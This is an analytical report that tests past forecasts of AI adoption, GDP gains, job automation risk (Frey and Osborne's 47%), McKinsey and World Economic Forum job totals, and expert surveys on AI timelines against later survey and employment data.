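McKinsey expected about 70% of companies to adopt at least one kind of AI by 2030. According to its own yearly surveys, adoption passed that level by early 2024. The share of respondents whose organisations used AI in at least one part of the business was 20% in 2017, 50% in 2022, 72% in early 2024 and 88% in 2025.

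Carollo and colleagues conclude from official surveys that most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

| Survey | What counts as use | Who answers | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2025 | Regular use in at least one business function | Managers and other staff in many countries | 88% |
| US Census Bureau, autumn 2025 | Use in the past two weeks to produce goods or services | Representative sample of US firms | About 10% |
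| US Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Use in the past two weeks in any business function | Representative sample of US firms | About 18% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | Use of at least one AI technology | EU firms with ten or more employees | 20% |

Question wording explains part of the difference. The Census Bureau's figure rose from about 10% to about 18% within a few months, mostly because the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, not just in producing goods or services. A company whose marketing department drafts emails with a chatbot might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

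The choice of companies probably matters more. Most firms are very small, and Soto and colleagues find that larger firms generally use AI more. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 workers each, of which 10% use AI, and 10 firms with 500 workers each, of which 70% do. Only 16% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 61% of the workers. A survey that mainly reaches large companies will get a figure much closer to 61% than to 16%. McKinsey's respondents also chose to answer a consultancy's questions, so they may be more interested in AI than most managers.

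Employees may also use AI without their employer counting it. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) says that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 reported using AI tools by late 2024, when the Census Bureau still put the share of firms using AI below 10%. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) lists how many firms use AI, and what for, among the fundamental questions that researchers still need to answer properly.

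McKinsey's projection counted a company as an adopter even if it had only tested one technology in one function. The claim has held under that definition, which McKinsey's survey follows more closely than the official surveys do. The official surveys are closer to what most people would understand by "70% of companies", and they put adoption far below 70%, with four years left.

Neither reading shows whether the projected GDP gain is on course, because the gain also depends on how many companies fully absorb AI, and none of the surveys in the table measures that. Soto and colleagues cite other surveys that find shallow use even where many companies report using AI.

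### What 2027 to 2030 would have to show

If this year's growth is similar to last year's, world GDP in 2026 will be about $98 trillion in the 2016 prices that PwC used. To reach the roughly $130 trillion that PwC projected with AI, the world economy would have to grow by more than 7% a year until 2030. It has not grown that fast in any year since the World Bank's series began in 1961. Even PwC's baseline of $114 trillion would require nearly 4% growth a year.

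PwC's claim, however, covers only AI's contribution. If AI has raised world GDP by 1% so far, a generous reading of the evidence, it would have to add about 3 percentage points of growth in each of the next four years to reach PwC's 13.8%. McKinsey's 16% would take about 3.5 points a year. In the United States, PwC's productivity gain alone would probably require productivity to grow by 3% or more a year through 2030. Productivity grew that fast in the third quarter of 2026, but that pace would have to become typical.

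The source of the growth would also matter. Productivity would have to rise faster in industries that use AI heavily than in those that don't, and the gap would have to widen. Total factor productivity would have to rise as well as investment, since a jump in GDP that came mostly from building more data centres would not count. Companies outside the technology sector would need to show gains too.

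Even if GDP in 2030 matched one of the totals, the model behind that total could still be wrong. Both models predate today's language models, and PwC deliberately left out technologies that nobody had yet conceived of. Suppose AI raises world GDP by 13.8% in 2030, but 10 points of the gain come from generative AI that PwC's model did not include. The technologies PwC did model would then have contributed 3.8 points, and its estimate for them would have been more than three times their actual contribution.

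## The estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk

PwC and Accenture both used Frey and Osborne's research to decide how much labour AI could replace, so their GDP projections depend partly on yes-or-no judgements that a small group made in Oxford in 2013. The group judged 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702 occupations covering 138 million US jobs. The model put 47% of those jobs at high risk of automation.

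### The 70 labels

Frey and Osborne took the occupations from O*NET, a US government database that lists each occupation's tasks and rates the abilities it requires. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task lists and judged whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work, assuming enough data was available. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do every task, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a critique from the University of Melbourne, counts 37 ones and 33 zeros.

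The researchers gave accountants and auditors a 1. O*NET says people in these jobs examine and interpret accounting records to give advice or prepare statements. Coelli and Borland find the label hard to understand, because the tasks include interviewing an organisation's staff, interpreting how well it is doing and designing its accounting systems. They suspect that the researchers knew little about some of the jobs and, like experts in other fields, tended to overestimate the effects of their own field. Language models can now interpret documents, but that does not make the label right, because the question was about the equipment of 2013.

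The assumption that data would be available also left the work of gathering it out of consideration. Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1, meaning automatable, are non-routine office or professional jobs. In twelve of them, gathering information is at least as important as in the average occupation.

### From nine ratings to a probability

Frey and Osborne then chose nine O*NET variables to represent three "bottlenecks", the kinds of work that engineers did not yet know how to automate:

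- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job involves cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Most of these variables measure the level of ability that a job requires. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

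A program called a classifier learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the nine ratings related to the labels. It gave each occupation a score, f, and turned the score into a probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f)).

The classifier was a Gaussian process, which gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar ratings. An occupation unlike any of the 70 hand-labelled occupations gets a probability near 0.5.

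Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, using 100 random splits. Given a random pair of occupations, one labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it gave the first a higher probability about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They took this as evidence that their results did not depend much on which 70 occupations they had chosen. But the test only measures whether the labels fit a consistent pattern. If the group had misjudged every office job in the same way, the classifier would have learned the mistake and still scored well on the test.

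Accountants and auditors got a probability of 0.94, above the 0.7 cut-off for high risk, so all accountants and auditors in the United States counted towards the 47%. Surveyors were also labelled 1, but the classifier gave them a probability of only 0.38, so none of them counted.

The cut-off was arbitrary, and the result changes a lot with it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share using employment figures that leave out the self-employed, and got 64% with a cut-off of 0.5, 48% with 0.7 and 31% with 0.9. But the labels do more than the cut-off to make the number high. Weighting every job by its probability, with no cut-off, would still put more than half of US employment at risk. The group gave a 1 to just over half of the occupations it judged, and it had picked those occupations because they seemed easy to judge, so they may not represent the whole economy.

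### Two waves and a plateau

Few occupations had a probability in the middle of the range. Frey and Osborne suggested that this pattern could show the order in which jobs would be automated. Computers would first replace most workers in transport and logistics, and many in office support and production. Progress would then slow until engineers overcame the bottlenecks, and creative and social work would be automated last.

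Coelli and Borland think the gap in the middle is much more likely to be an artefact of the method, since this kind of model tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1 when about half the labels are 1. Their explanation is more convincing because the classifier had no information about dates. A probability of 0.94 instead of 0.75 means only that an occupation looks more like the occupations labelled 1, not that machines will be able to do the job sooner.

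"The Future of Employment" (2013) gave only a loose window of a decade or two for the 47%, but it was more definite about which occupations were unlikely to be automated in that time. These were occupations that involve complex perception and manipulation, creative intelligence or social intelligence.

The probabilities do not follow this argument for manual work. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average rating for manual dexterity was 36 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland found that the hand-made labels had no clear relation to any of the three perception and manipulation variables, and that the final probabilities rose with all three. If dexterity is a bottleneck, the probabilities should have fallen. The classifier gave roofers a probability of 0.90 and carpet installers 0.87. It mostly ranked occupations by how little creative and social ability they needed.

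### Why later estimates were 9% and 14%

Other researchers applied the same probabilities to other countries and got shares from about 35% in Finland to 59% in Germany. These differences came entirely from each country's mix of occupations, because the method assumed that all accountants, for example, had the same risk, both within and across countries.

In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn dropped the second assumption. They used PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills that asks workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated how the answers related to the 2013 probabilities and used that relationship to calculate a separate risk for each worker. They estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable in the United States, the same as the average across the 21 countries studied. The figures ranged from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

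Arntz and colleagues say the gap between 47% and 9% arises because many workers, even in high-risk occupations, do some tasks that are hard to automate. For example, suppose an occupation has 100 workers and an automation probability of 0.8. The occupation-based method counts all 100 as high-risk. If 70 of them also deal with customers face to face, the survey-based method might give those 70 a probability of 0.5 and the other 30 a probability of 0.9, so only 30 would be above the cut-off.

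Coelli and Borland dispute this explanation. The US survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and cover a limited set of tasks, which moves the estimated probabilities towards the middle. If a group contains two equally large occupations with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35, its average is 0.65, and nobody in it counts as high-risk. The high-risk share therefore falls even if everyone within each occupation does the same work.

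The next OECD study, Nedelkoska and Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), helps to assess this objection because it used finer occupation classes. It also tried to match the original bottlenecks more closely. Quintini's 2019 presentation of the same title explains that the Canadian part of the survey supplied the occupational detail. *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (IZA World of Labor, 2018) reports that 14% of jobs across 32 countries had a probability of automation above 0.7, but Hyee, writing for the OECD, puts the US share at 10%. Finer occupation classes therefore left the US estimate almost unchanged, so broad groups are unlikely to explain most of the gap, though the limited range of survey questions still might.

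The estimates of 47%, 14% and 9% all depend on the same expert judgements from 2013, though people often cite them as if they came from rival views of what machines can do. If the Oxford group misjudged accountants, for example, the mistake carried over into the lower estimates too.

### What happened to employment

Four studies, using different data and methods, compared the risk scores with later changes in employment. All found that employment tended to grow less, or shrink more, in occupations with higher scores.

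| Test | Data | Employment in high-risk occupations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 701 US occupations, 2013–2018 | +7.4% | +10.9% in all others |
| Georgieff and Milanez | 38 occupations in 21 countries, 2012–2019 | +6% | +18% in low-risk jobs |
| ITIF | US occupations, 2013–2021 | Slightly weaker growth at higher scores | Correlation of 0.26 in strength |
| Broady and colleagues | 70 US occupations, 2019–2024 | −3% on average | +8% on average in low-risk occupations |

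Coelli and Borland ran the most careful of these tests. They gave larger occupations more weight and estimated the relationship

employment growth in % = 13.0 − 6.6 × probability of automation.

An occupation with a probability of 1 would thus have grown by about 6% in five years, compared with 13% for one with a probability of 0. The relationship is statistically clear, but it explains only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations. Employment of personal care aides, with a probability of 0.74, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

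They also checked whether the scores were more useful than an older method, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine or non-routine, and manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical work and sales, grew by only about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11% to 12%. Once the calculation included these groups, the 2013 scores no longer had a clear relationship with employment. Up to 2018, the scores added little to the predictions of existing methods, which Frey and Osborne had called inadequate for the new technology. But five years is a short test of a claim about a decade or two, and the test ended before language models came into wide use.

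The OECD's test, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021), found that employment grew in all 21 countries. Hyee notes that growth was not slower in countries with a higher overall risk in 2012. But Marrison, who summarised the study for the US non-profit SSTI, lists clerical workers, skilled agricultural workers, and metal and machinery workers among those whose prospects had worsened.

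Low-educated workers became more concentrated in high-risk jobs during those years, but their employment rate did not fall relative to that of other groups, largely because there were fewer low-educated workers. Demand for one kind of work in a country can therefore fall a good deal without raising unemployment, if fewer young people enter that work as older workers retire.

In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, published a much blunter verdict, titled *Oops*. *Oops* treats the 47% as a prediction of jobs that technology would eliminate, and points out that the US economy had instead added 16 million jobs since 2013. A correlation of 0.26 between the scores and employment growth means that the scores account for about 7% of the variation in growth. ITIF also notes that employment of insurance underwriters, who had a 0.99 probability of automation,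 grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest probability of any occupation, fell by 8.9%.

Individual examples can support either side, though. Telemarketers are at the top of the 2013 ranking, and *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that their employment fell by 51% between 2019 and 2024. The paper is the most recent of the four tests, but it covers only a tenth of the occupations, chosen because language models seem either very useful or nearly useless for them.

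Broady and colleagues also weight every occupation equally in their averages, regardless of its size. Employment fell by an average of 6% in moderate-risk occupations and 3% in high-risk ones, but the high-risk group includes fashion models, whose employment rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average would also be about −6%. The difference between these two groups and the low-risk occupations is better evidence than the difference between the moderate- and high-risk groups.

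### What could count against the estimate

Frey and Osborne can reply to all four tests that they estimated technical potential, not job losses. Coelli and Borland accept this. They asked only whether the scores could explain any of the changes in employment, which seems a fair minimum for a measure people use to plan for the future of work.

Without a date, the 47% estimate cannot be checked. In the statistical model, the true answer for an occupation becomes known only once machines have taken it over, "at some indeterminate point in the future". A high-probability occupation that people still do could be automated later, so it can never prove the estimate wrong.

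The estimate could be tested if its probabilities were tied to a date. About 320 occupations have a probability of 0.7 or more, with an average of about 0.88. If the probabilities apply to 2033, the end of the longer window, machines should be able to do every task in roughly 280 of these occupations by then, and it is too early to judge the estimate. Researchers could test this directly by giving machines the task lists, regardless of whether employers had chosen to automate the jobs. A result of 100 occupations would be strong evidence against the estimate, but 250 would be close enough, because the scores all depend on the same 70 labels and their errors would tend to go in the same direction.

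Some other claims in the 2013 paper are easier to test today, such as its description of forklifts and agricultural vehicles as "imminently automatable" and the low probabilities of automation it gave for creative and social work.

### The occupations rated safe

Frey and Osborne used jokes to illustrate why creative work was hard to automate. They argued that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's and a way to judge the joke's subtlety. In a 2024 experiment that Broady and colleagues describe, people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans. In another, from 2025, several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people.

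Stronger evidence comes from occupations with very low probabilities of automation. Mathematicians had a probability of 0.047 because their work requires so much originality. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as an example of AI speeding up research. Developers of application software had a probability of 0.042. According to Broady and colleagues, Spotify has since announced that most of its developers no longer need to write their own code and only review what AI has written. Both examples concern the part of the job that was supposed to protect it from automation, although neither means that machines can do the whole job, which was the standard in 2013.

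Newer measures of exposure are based on what language models actually do. Broady and colleagues used a study by Tomlinson and colleagues that matched 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot in 2024 to work activities in O*NET. An occupation gets a high "AI applicability score" if people successfully use Copilot for a broad share of its activities.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability score | US employment, 2019–2024 |
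|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | −1% |
| Management analysts | 0.13 | 0.35 | +26% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Operators of forklifts and similar vehicles | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |

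The two rankings often disagree. Of the 16 occupations in the sample that the 2013 study rated low-risk, 12 are among those where Copilot is most useful. Of the 36 it rated high-risk, 21 are among those where Copilot is least useful. The rankings agree about telemarketers, telephone operators and several kinds of clerk, whose work is routine and done in words.

Copilot usage data is an imperfect test of the 2013 ranking. Copilot is a chatbot, so the data cannot show what robots or driverless vehicles can do, and a high score may mean only that AI helps with the work. Broady and colleagues also describe rapid progress in robotics, including humanoid robots that can recover after dropping an object. Even so, the order in which machines would take on different kinds of work was central to the 2013 argument, and that order has turned out wrong for work done with language. The paper's argument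 that dexterity would be hard to automate has held up better than its probabilities, which largely did not reflect that argument.

The newer scores have not predicted job losses either. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in the occupations with the highest applicability scores and fell by 1% in those with the lowest. Wages rose by more than 20% in both groups. The pandemic explains some of this, since it hit manual and in-person work hard in 2020. The data also end in 2024, and models have become much better since.

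### AI and employment now

Studies of the whole US labour market still find little effect from AI. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis by June 2026, call the effects so far small and somewhat mixed, and think most of the transition is probably still to come. An October 2025 study by Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution reached a similar conclusion. According to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*, it found that the mix of occupations was already shifting before ChatGPT came out.

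The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied records from the payroll company ADP. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) describes its results as some of the earliest large-scale evidence consistent with AI significantly and disproportionately affecting entry-level workers. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says AI may be part of the reason new graduates face a tough job market.

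Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviews recent studies and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. Equitable Growth's guide to this research (2026) attributes the conflicting results partly to differences in definitions, data and motives.

AI could reduce employment among young workers and barely change the national figures. Suppose young people in occupations exposed to AI hold 3% of all jobs, and employers cut those jobs by 15%. Total employment would fall by less than half a percent, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. To attribute such a fall to AI, researchers have to compare these workers both with older colleagues in the same occupations and with young people in occupations that AI affects less. If hiring of young people had weakened across all occupations, a slow economy would be the more likely cause.

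Layoff announcements are a poor substitute for such comparisons. Broady and colleagues cite figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas showing that US employers announced about 300,000 job cuts in the first four months of 2026. The firm suggested that technology companies were spending money on AI that had previously paid for jobs, even where AI was not replacing those jobs. Someone laid off because their employer is buying chips has lost their job because of AI, but no measure of which tasks AI can do would have predicted that layoff.

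If the early findings on young workers hold up, they will also count against another part of the 2013 study. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-skill and low-wage workers in the near future, and rated occupations that require a degree as the safest. Concern is now greatest for young workers, including new graduates.

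## Job totals from consultancies and employer surveys

Frey and Osborne estimated a share of jobs in one country. The McKinsey Global Institute and the World Economic Forum published worldwide counts of jobs lost. McKinsey calculated how much work machines could take over by 2030, while the Forum asked large employers about their plans and scaled up the answers.

### McKinsey's scenarios for 2030

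McKinsey's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) covered 46 countries and more than 800 occupations. The calculation was roughly

workers displaced = workforce × share of work machines could do × share of that work employers automate.

McKinsey's scenarios for the number of workers displaced by automation by 2030 range from close to zero to about 800 million, and most of that range comes from assumptions about how quickly employers adopt the technology. If machines could do half of all the work in a workforce of 2.7 billion people, automating 60% of that half would displace about 800 million workers, as in the fastest scenario, and automating 30% would displace about 400 million, as in the middle one. In the slowest scenario, employers automate very little.

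These "workers" are mostly fractions of jobs added together. According to Workplace Insight's *Up to 800 million jobs will be displaced by automation* (2017), machines could do every activity in only 5% of occupations, but at least a third of the activities in about 60% of them. If machines take over 30% of ten people's work, that counts as three displaced workers, even if the employer keeps all ten and gives them other work.

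McKinsey also expected new jobs to appear. It estimated that up to 375 million people, less than half of the 800 million, might have to change jobs and learn new skills, according to *The robots are coming*, an article on the Forum's website (Gray, 2017). Susan Lund, who co-wrote the McKinsey study, said there would be enough jobs for everyone "in most scenarios".

News coverage soon dropped the low end of the range. The Star's *Robots are coming for jobs of as many as 800 million worldwide* (2017) put the fastest scenario in its headline, and Gray gave no other total for displaced workers. Meyer (2017), in *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs*, gave a range starting at 400 million and wrote that these jobs "will be automated". Workplace Insight called 400 million "the lower end of the forecast", although it was the middle. Public Radio of Armenia, relaying a BBC story in *Robots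 to take 800 million jobs by 2030*, wrote that up to 800 million people "will lose their jobs".

A reader of Meyer's article would think McKinsey expected at least 400 million jobs to be lost. Campus Technology included the low end of McKinsey's range, "almost zero". But a range from almost zero to 800 million makes a poor headline, so McKinsey could have expected most editors to pick the largest number.

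The scenarios run to 2030, so it is too early to judge them. In the middle one, automation would displace about 30 million workers a year from 2017 to 2030. Most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the fastest scenario would now require a very steep rise in automation.

### From 313 companies to 75 million jobs

The Forum ran its survey online between November 2017 and July 2018. According to its methodology, *Appendix A* (World Economic Forum, 2018), it wanted the views of heads of personnel and chief executives at leading companies, including each country's 100 largest employers. It received 313 responses from companies that together employed more than 15 million people. The survey did not cover small and medium-sized firms or informal work, which is common in developing countries.

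Each company estimated what share of its workforce was in roles with growing, stable or declining demand, and what those shares would be in 2022. Together, the companies expected declining roles to shrink from 31% of employees to 21% and growing roles to expand from 16% to 27%. The Forum calculated that the companies in the sample would lose 984,000 jobs and gain 1.74 million.

According to a footnote in *Preparing the Future Workforce* (World Economic Forum, 2018), the Forum then applied these shares to the International Labour Organization's figures for non-agricultural employment in 2018 and 2022, after narrowing them to people working for large businesses. This produced the headline totals of 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created. Each is about 76 times the corresponding total for the sample.

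The sample covers 15 million workers but contains only 313 companies' answers. The Forum recruited these companies through its membership and partner organisations rather than at random, so they could easily differ from other large employers in how much they planned to automate.

The scaling also seems to have produced much of the published net gain of 58 million jobs. In the 2018 shares, a loss of ten percentage points nearly cancels a gain of eleven. The totals probably show a larger gain because the Forum expected total employment to grow, and 27% of a larger workforce is more jobs.

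The effect is easier to see in the 2020 edition. According to *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025* (World Economic Forum), employers expected declining roles to fall from 15.4% to 9% of the workforce and growing roles to rise from 7.8% to 13.5%. If the workforce stayed the same size, these shares would mean a net loss, because 6.4 points is more than 5.7. But the Forum published 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created, a net gain. Both numbers come out right if the workforce grows from about 1.47 billion to 1.57 billion:

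- Lost: 15.4% × 1.47 billion − 9% × 1.57 billion ≈ 85 million.
- Created: 13.5% × 1.57 billion − 7.8% × 1.47 billion ≈ 97 million.

If the Forum calculated the totals this way, the net gain came from projected employment growth, and employers' answers alone implied a net loss.

The Forum's 2018 report describes the workers covered by its job totals as employees of large firms worldwide, but the press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2018), limits them to the 20 economies in the survey. The release's full headline also included the claim that the "robot revolution" would "still create 58 million net new jobs", without indicating that this was one of several estimates.

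### Why the totals cannot be compared

The Forum has published new totals every two or three years, but those from 2018 and 2020 cover different lengths of time. The 2018 figure for job destruction, 75 million over four years, is about 19 million a year. The 2020 figure, 85 million over five years, is 17 million a year. On these figures, the yearly rate of job destruction fell slightly, although the NZ Herald compared the two sets and quoted a statement that the rate had gone up. The rate of job creation fell much more, from about 33 million a year to 19 million.

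The survey samples and the number of jobs the totals cover have also changed. The 2020 sample was nearly 300 businesses with 8 million workers, according to *The labour market is harnessing the power of technology*, an article in the magazine of the Russian petrochemical company Sibur. *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (World Economic Forum, 2023) had a larger sample but applied its totals to only 673 million jobs. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) surveyed over 1,000 employers. WORKTECH Academy's *Jobs market set for major disruption says World Economic Forum* gives the 2025 totals as 8% and 14% of employment, which implies a base of about 1.2 billion jobs.

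| Edition | Companies | Period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Jobs covered by the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 313 | 2018–2022 | 75 million | 133 million | About 1.15 billion (implied) |
| 2020 | Nearly 300 | 2020–2025 | 85 million | 97 million | About 1.5 billion (implied) |
| 2023 | 803 | 2023–2027 | 83 million | 69 million | 673 million |
| 2025 | Over 1,000 | 2025–2030 | 92 million | 170 million | About 1.2 billion (implied) |

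The number of jobs lost barely changed between the 2020 and 2023 editions, but it doubled as a share of the jobs covered, from about 6% to 12%.

The later totals also have much broader causes, so quoting them as the effect of AI is a misreading. In 2018 and 2020 the Forum attributed the totals to a new division of labour between people and machines. In 2023 it included the wider economy and the move to cleaner energy, and employers expected the largest net losses to come from slow growth, supply problems and the cost of living. For 2025, *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, an independent summary, lists a net gain of only 1.8 million jobs from AI and information processing, compared with 78 million overall.

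### How fast employers thought they would automate

The Forum's surveys also contain a forecast that is easier to check. Each edition asked employers how much of their work machines did at the time and how much machines would do a few years later, so the forecast in one edition can be compared with what employers reported in a later one.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast | Later result |
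|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 | 34% in the 2023 edition |
| 2018 | 29% | More than half by 2025 | 22% mainly by technology and 30% jointly with people |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 | 22% mainly by technology and 30% jointly with people |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 | Not yet due |
| 2025 | 22% mainly by technology, 30% jointly | 34% mainly by technology, 33% jointly, by 2030 | Not yet due |

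In 2018, employers expected machines' share of work to rise by 13 percentage points in four years, but it rose by about five. In 2020 they expected a rise of 14 points in five years, but by the 2023 edition of the World Economic Forum's report it had risen by one. The Forum itself pointed out this second miss and reported that companies had lowered their expectations. The new forecast was 42% by 2027, the same figure employers had given in 2018 for 2022.

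Employers also pushed back their forecasts for individual tasks. In 2018, employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected machines to do 62% of the work of processing and finding information by 2022. In 2023, they expected machines to do 65% of information and data processing by 2027.

The results for 2025 are harder to judge because the Forum added a third answer, for work that people and technology do together. If machines did half of that joint work, their total share was 37%, ten percentage points below the 2020 forecast. They would have had to do five sixths of the joint work to reach 47%, and more than nine tenths of it to pass half of all work. Both forecasts for 2025 were probably much too high, but we can't be sure because the question changed.

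The earlier results are not fully comparable either. The World Economic Forum surveyed different companies each time and refined several questions for the 2023 edition, according to its methodology. In 2023 it asked what proportion of the time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and is therefore left to people. Some respondents may have reported what machines could do rather than what they were already doing. In that case, the 34% figure would overstate actual automation, and the earlier forecasts would be even further off.

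A machine's share of working time is also ambiguous. Payroll software can finish in seconds what once took clerks several days, so its share is tiny if a respondent counts the seconds and very large if they count the days saved. In 2018 employers estimated that machines already did 18% of reasoning and decision-making, and it is hard to tell what that figure measures. The levels therefore deserve little trust. Changes over time are somewhat more informative, as long as respondents kept making their estimates in about the same way.

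With those limits, the 2018 forecast for 2022 was right about the direction of change but wrong about the rate. Every forecast that can be tested so far seems to have been too high, whereas random mistakes would have made some too low. A likely reason is that executives were describing plans, and large software projects often take longer than planned. They may also have counted a technology as adopted when their company bought it, well before it took over much of the work.

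Employer surveys that look four or five years ahead are a reasonable guide to which roles employers want fewer of, because companies know their own budgets and hiring plans, and those plans still matter over that period. The Forum also argued that large companies influence their suppliers and local labour markets. It listed data entry clerks, payroll clerks and secretaries as declining roles in both 2018 and 2020, and routine clerical work had already been growing more slowly than other work in the United States.

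Adding up companies' plans is less reliable. If ten retailers each expect to win customers from the other nine, all ten will plan to hire, but most won't gain the customers they expected. A survey of existing companies also misses jobs at companies that don't exist yet. Researchers could measure these errors by returning to the same companies after four years and comparing their headcounts with their plans, but not by comparing a new sample of companies with an old one.

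### What employment statistics can show

In December 2017 the technology research firm Gartner predicted that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs by 2020 and create 2.3 million. The Forum's figure for jobs displaced by 2022 was about 40 times as large, although it covered two more years and more than just AI. No official statistics can show which prediction was closer to what happened.

Employment statistics mainly record how many people have jobs, and

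change in employment = jobs created − jobs lost.

Gartner's figures imply a net gain of 500,000 jobs. This net figure doesn't show how many jobs are created or lost, since creating 50 million and losing 49.5 million would give the same result. The gain is also too small to detect in a world workforce of more than three billion, where it comes to about one job in 6,000.

Some countries do publish gross figures, which count the jobs added at growing businesses and lost at shrinking ones, or the people hired and laid off. But these figures do not show which jobs technology created or eliminated. They can also miss changes within a company. If a bank replaces 100 tellers with 100 programmers, a count based on the size of businesses records no jobs lost or created, because the bank's headcount stays the same.

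Statistics on occupations are more useful because they can show whether the number of payroll clerks fell while employment in similar but less automatable work held steady. That would be evidence for one of the Forum's predictions about declining roles, though the figure would still be a net change. Nobody could check the 75 million figure by adding up such changes, because an occupation that lost a million jobs to software and gained a million from economic growth would show no change.

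The pandemic makes even this comparison difficult. It began in the final year of Gartner's forecast and within the Forum's first two forecast periods. In two months it destroyed more US jobs than the Great Recession had in two years, according to *COVID-19 accelerated the future of jobs. Here's how to protect workers* (World Economic Forum, 2020). Many of those jobs came back as businesses reopened, so the size and even the direction of a change in employment depend on which months a researcher compares.

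Leaving out 2020 would not solve the problem, because the pandemic also changed companies' plans for technology. More than 80% of employers in the Forum's 2020 survey expected to digitise more of their work and expand remote work, and about half were preparing to automate some jobs. If a shop closed its tills in 2020 and reopened with self-service machines, the pandemic and the technology both contributed to the cashiers' job losses. A forecast of jobs displaced by machines needs a rule for counting such losses, and neither Gartner nor the Forum gave one that could be applied to employment statistics. Their totals for 2020, 2022 and 2025 therefore cannot be checked.

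## Expert surveys on when AI would reach given abilities

Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts of when machines will be able to do particular tasks, which are easier to check than forecasts of job totals. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The survey covered 32 tasks, and more than ten years of results are now available to compare with the forecasts.

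### From 352 answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. Half of them named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 50 years. For each person, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that climbs from zero towards 100%, as closely as possible to the three points. Then they averaged the curves:

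F(t) = [F1(t) + F2(t) + … + Fn(t)] ÷ n,

where F1(t) is the first respondent's probability that the event has happened by year t. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The year when the average forecast reaches 50% may not match anyone's opinion. If half of the respondents give an event a 90% chance by 2050 and the other half give it 10%, the average is 50%, which nobody believes. Opinions differed widely in 2016, when respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the survey data, recommends showing the range of answers, and makes this recommendation more confidently than any about changing how they are averaged.

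Each respondent saw only four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so each task's date comes from about 24 to 52 people. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

### Tasks or occupations

The experts surveyed gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation only within 122 years. Both the gap and the order of these dates are strange. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could do every occupation, and full automation should not come later.

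The raw answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) are also inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks within 20 years, but only a 0.01% chance that they would be able to do all occupations. Respondents who named years put the automation of AI research 50 years away, but expected machines to be able to do every task in 40.

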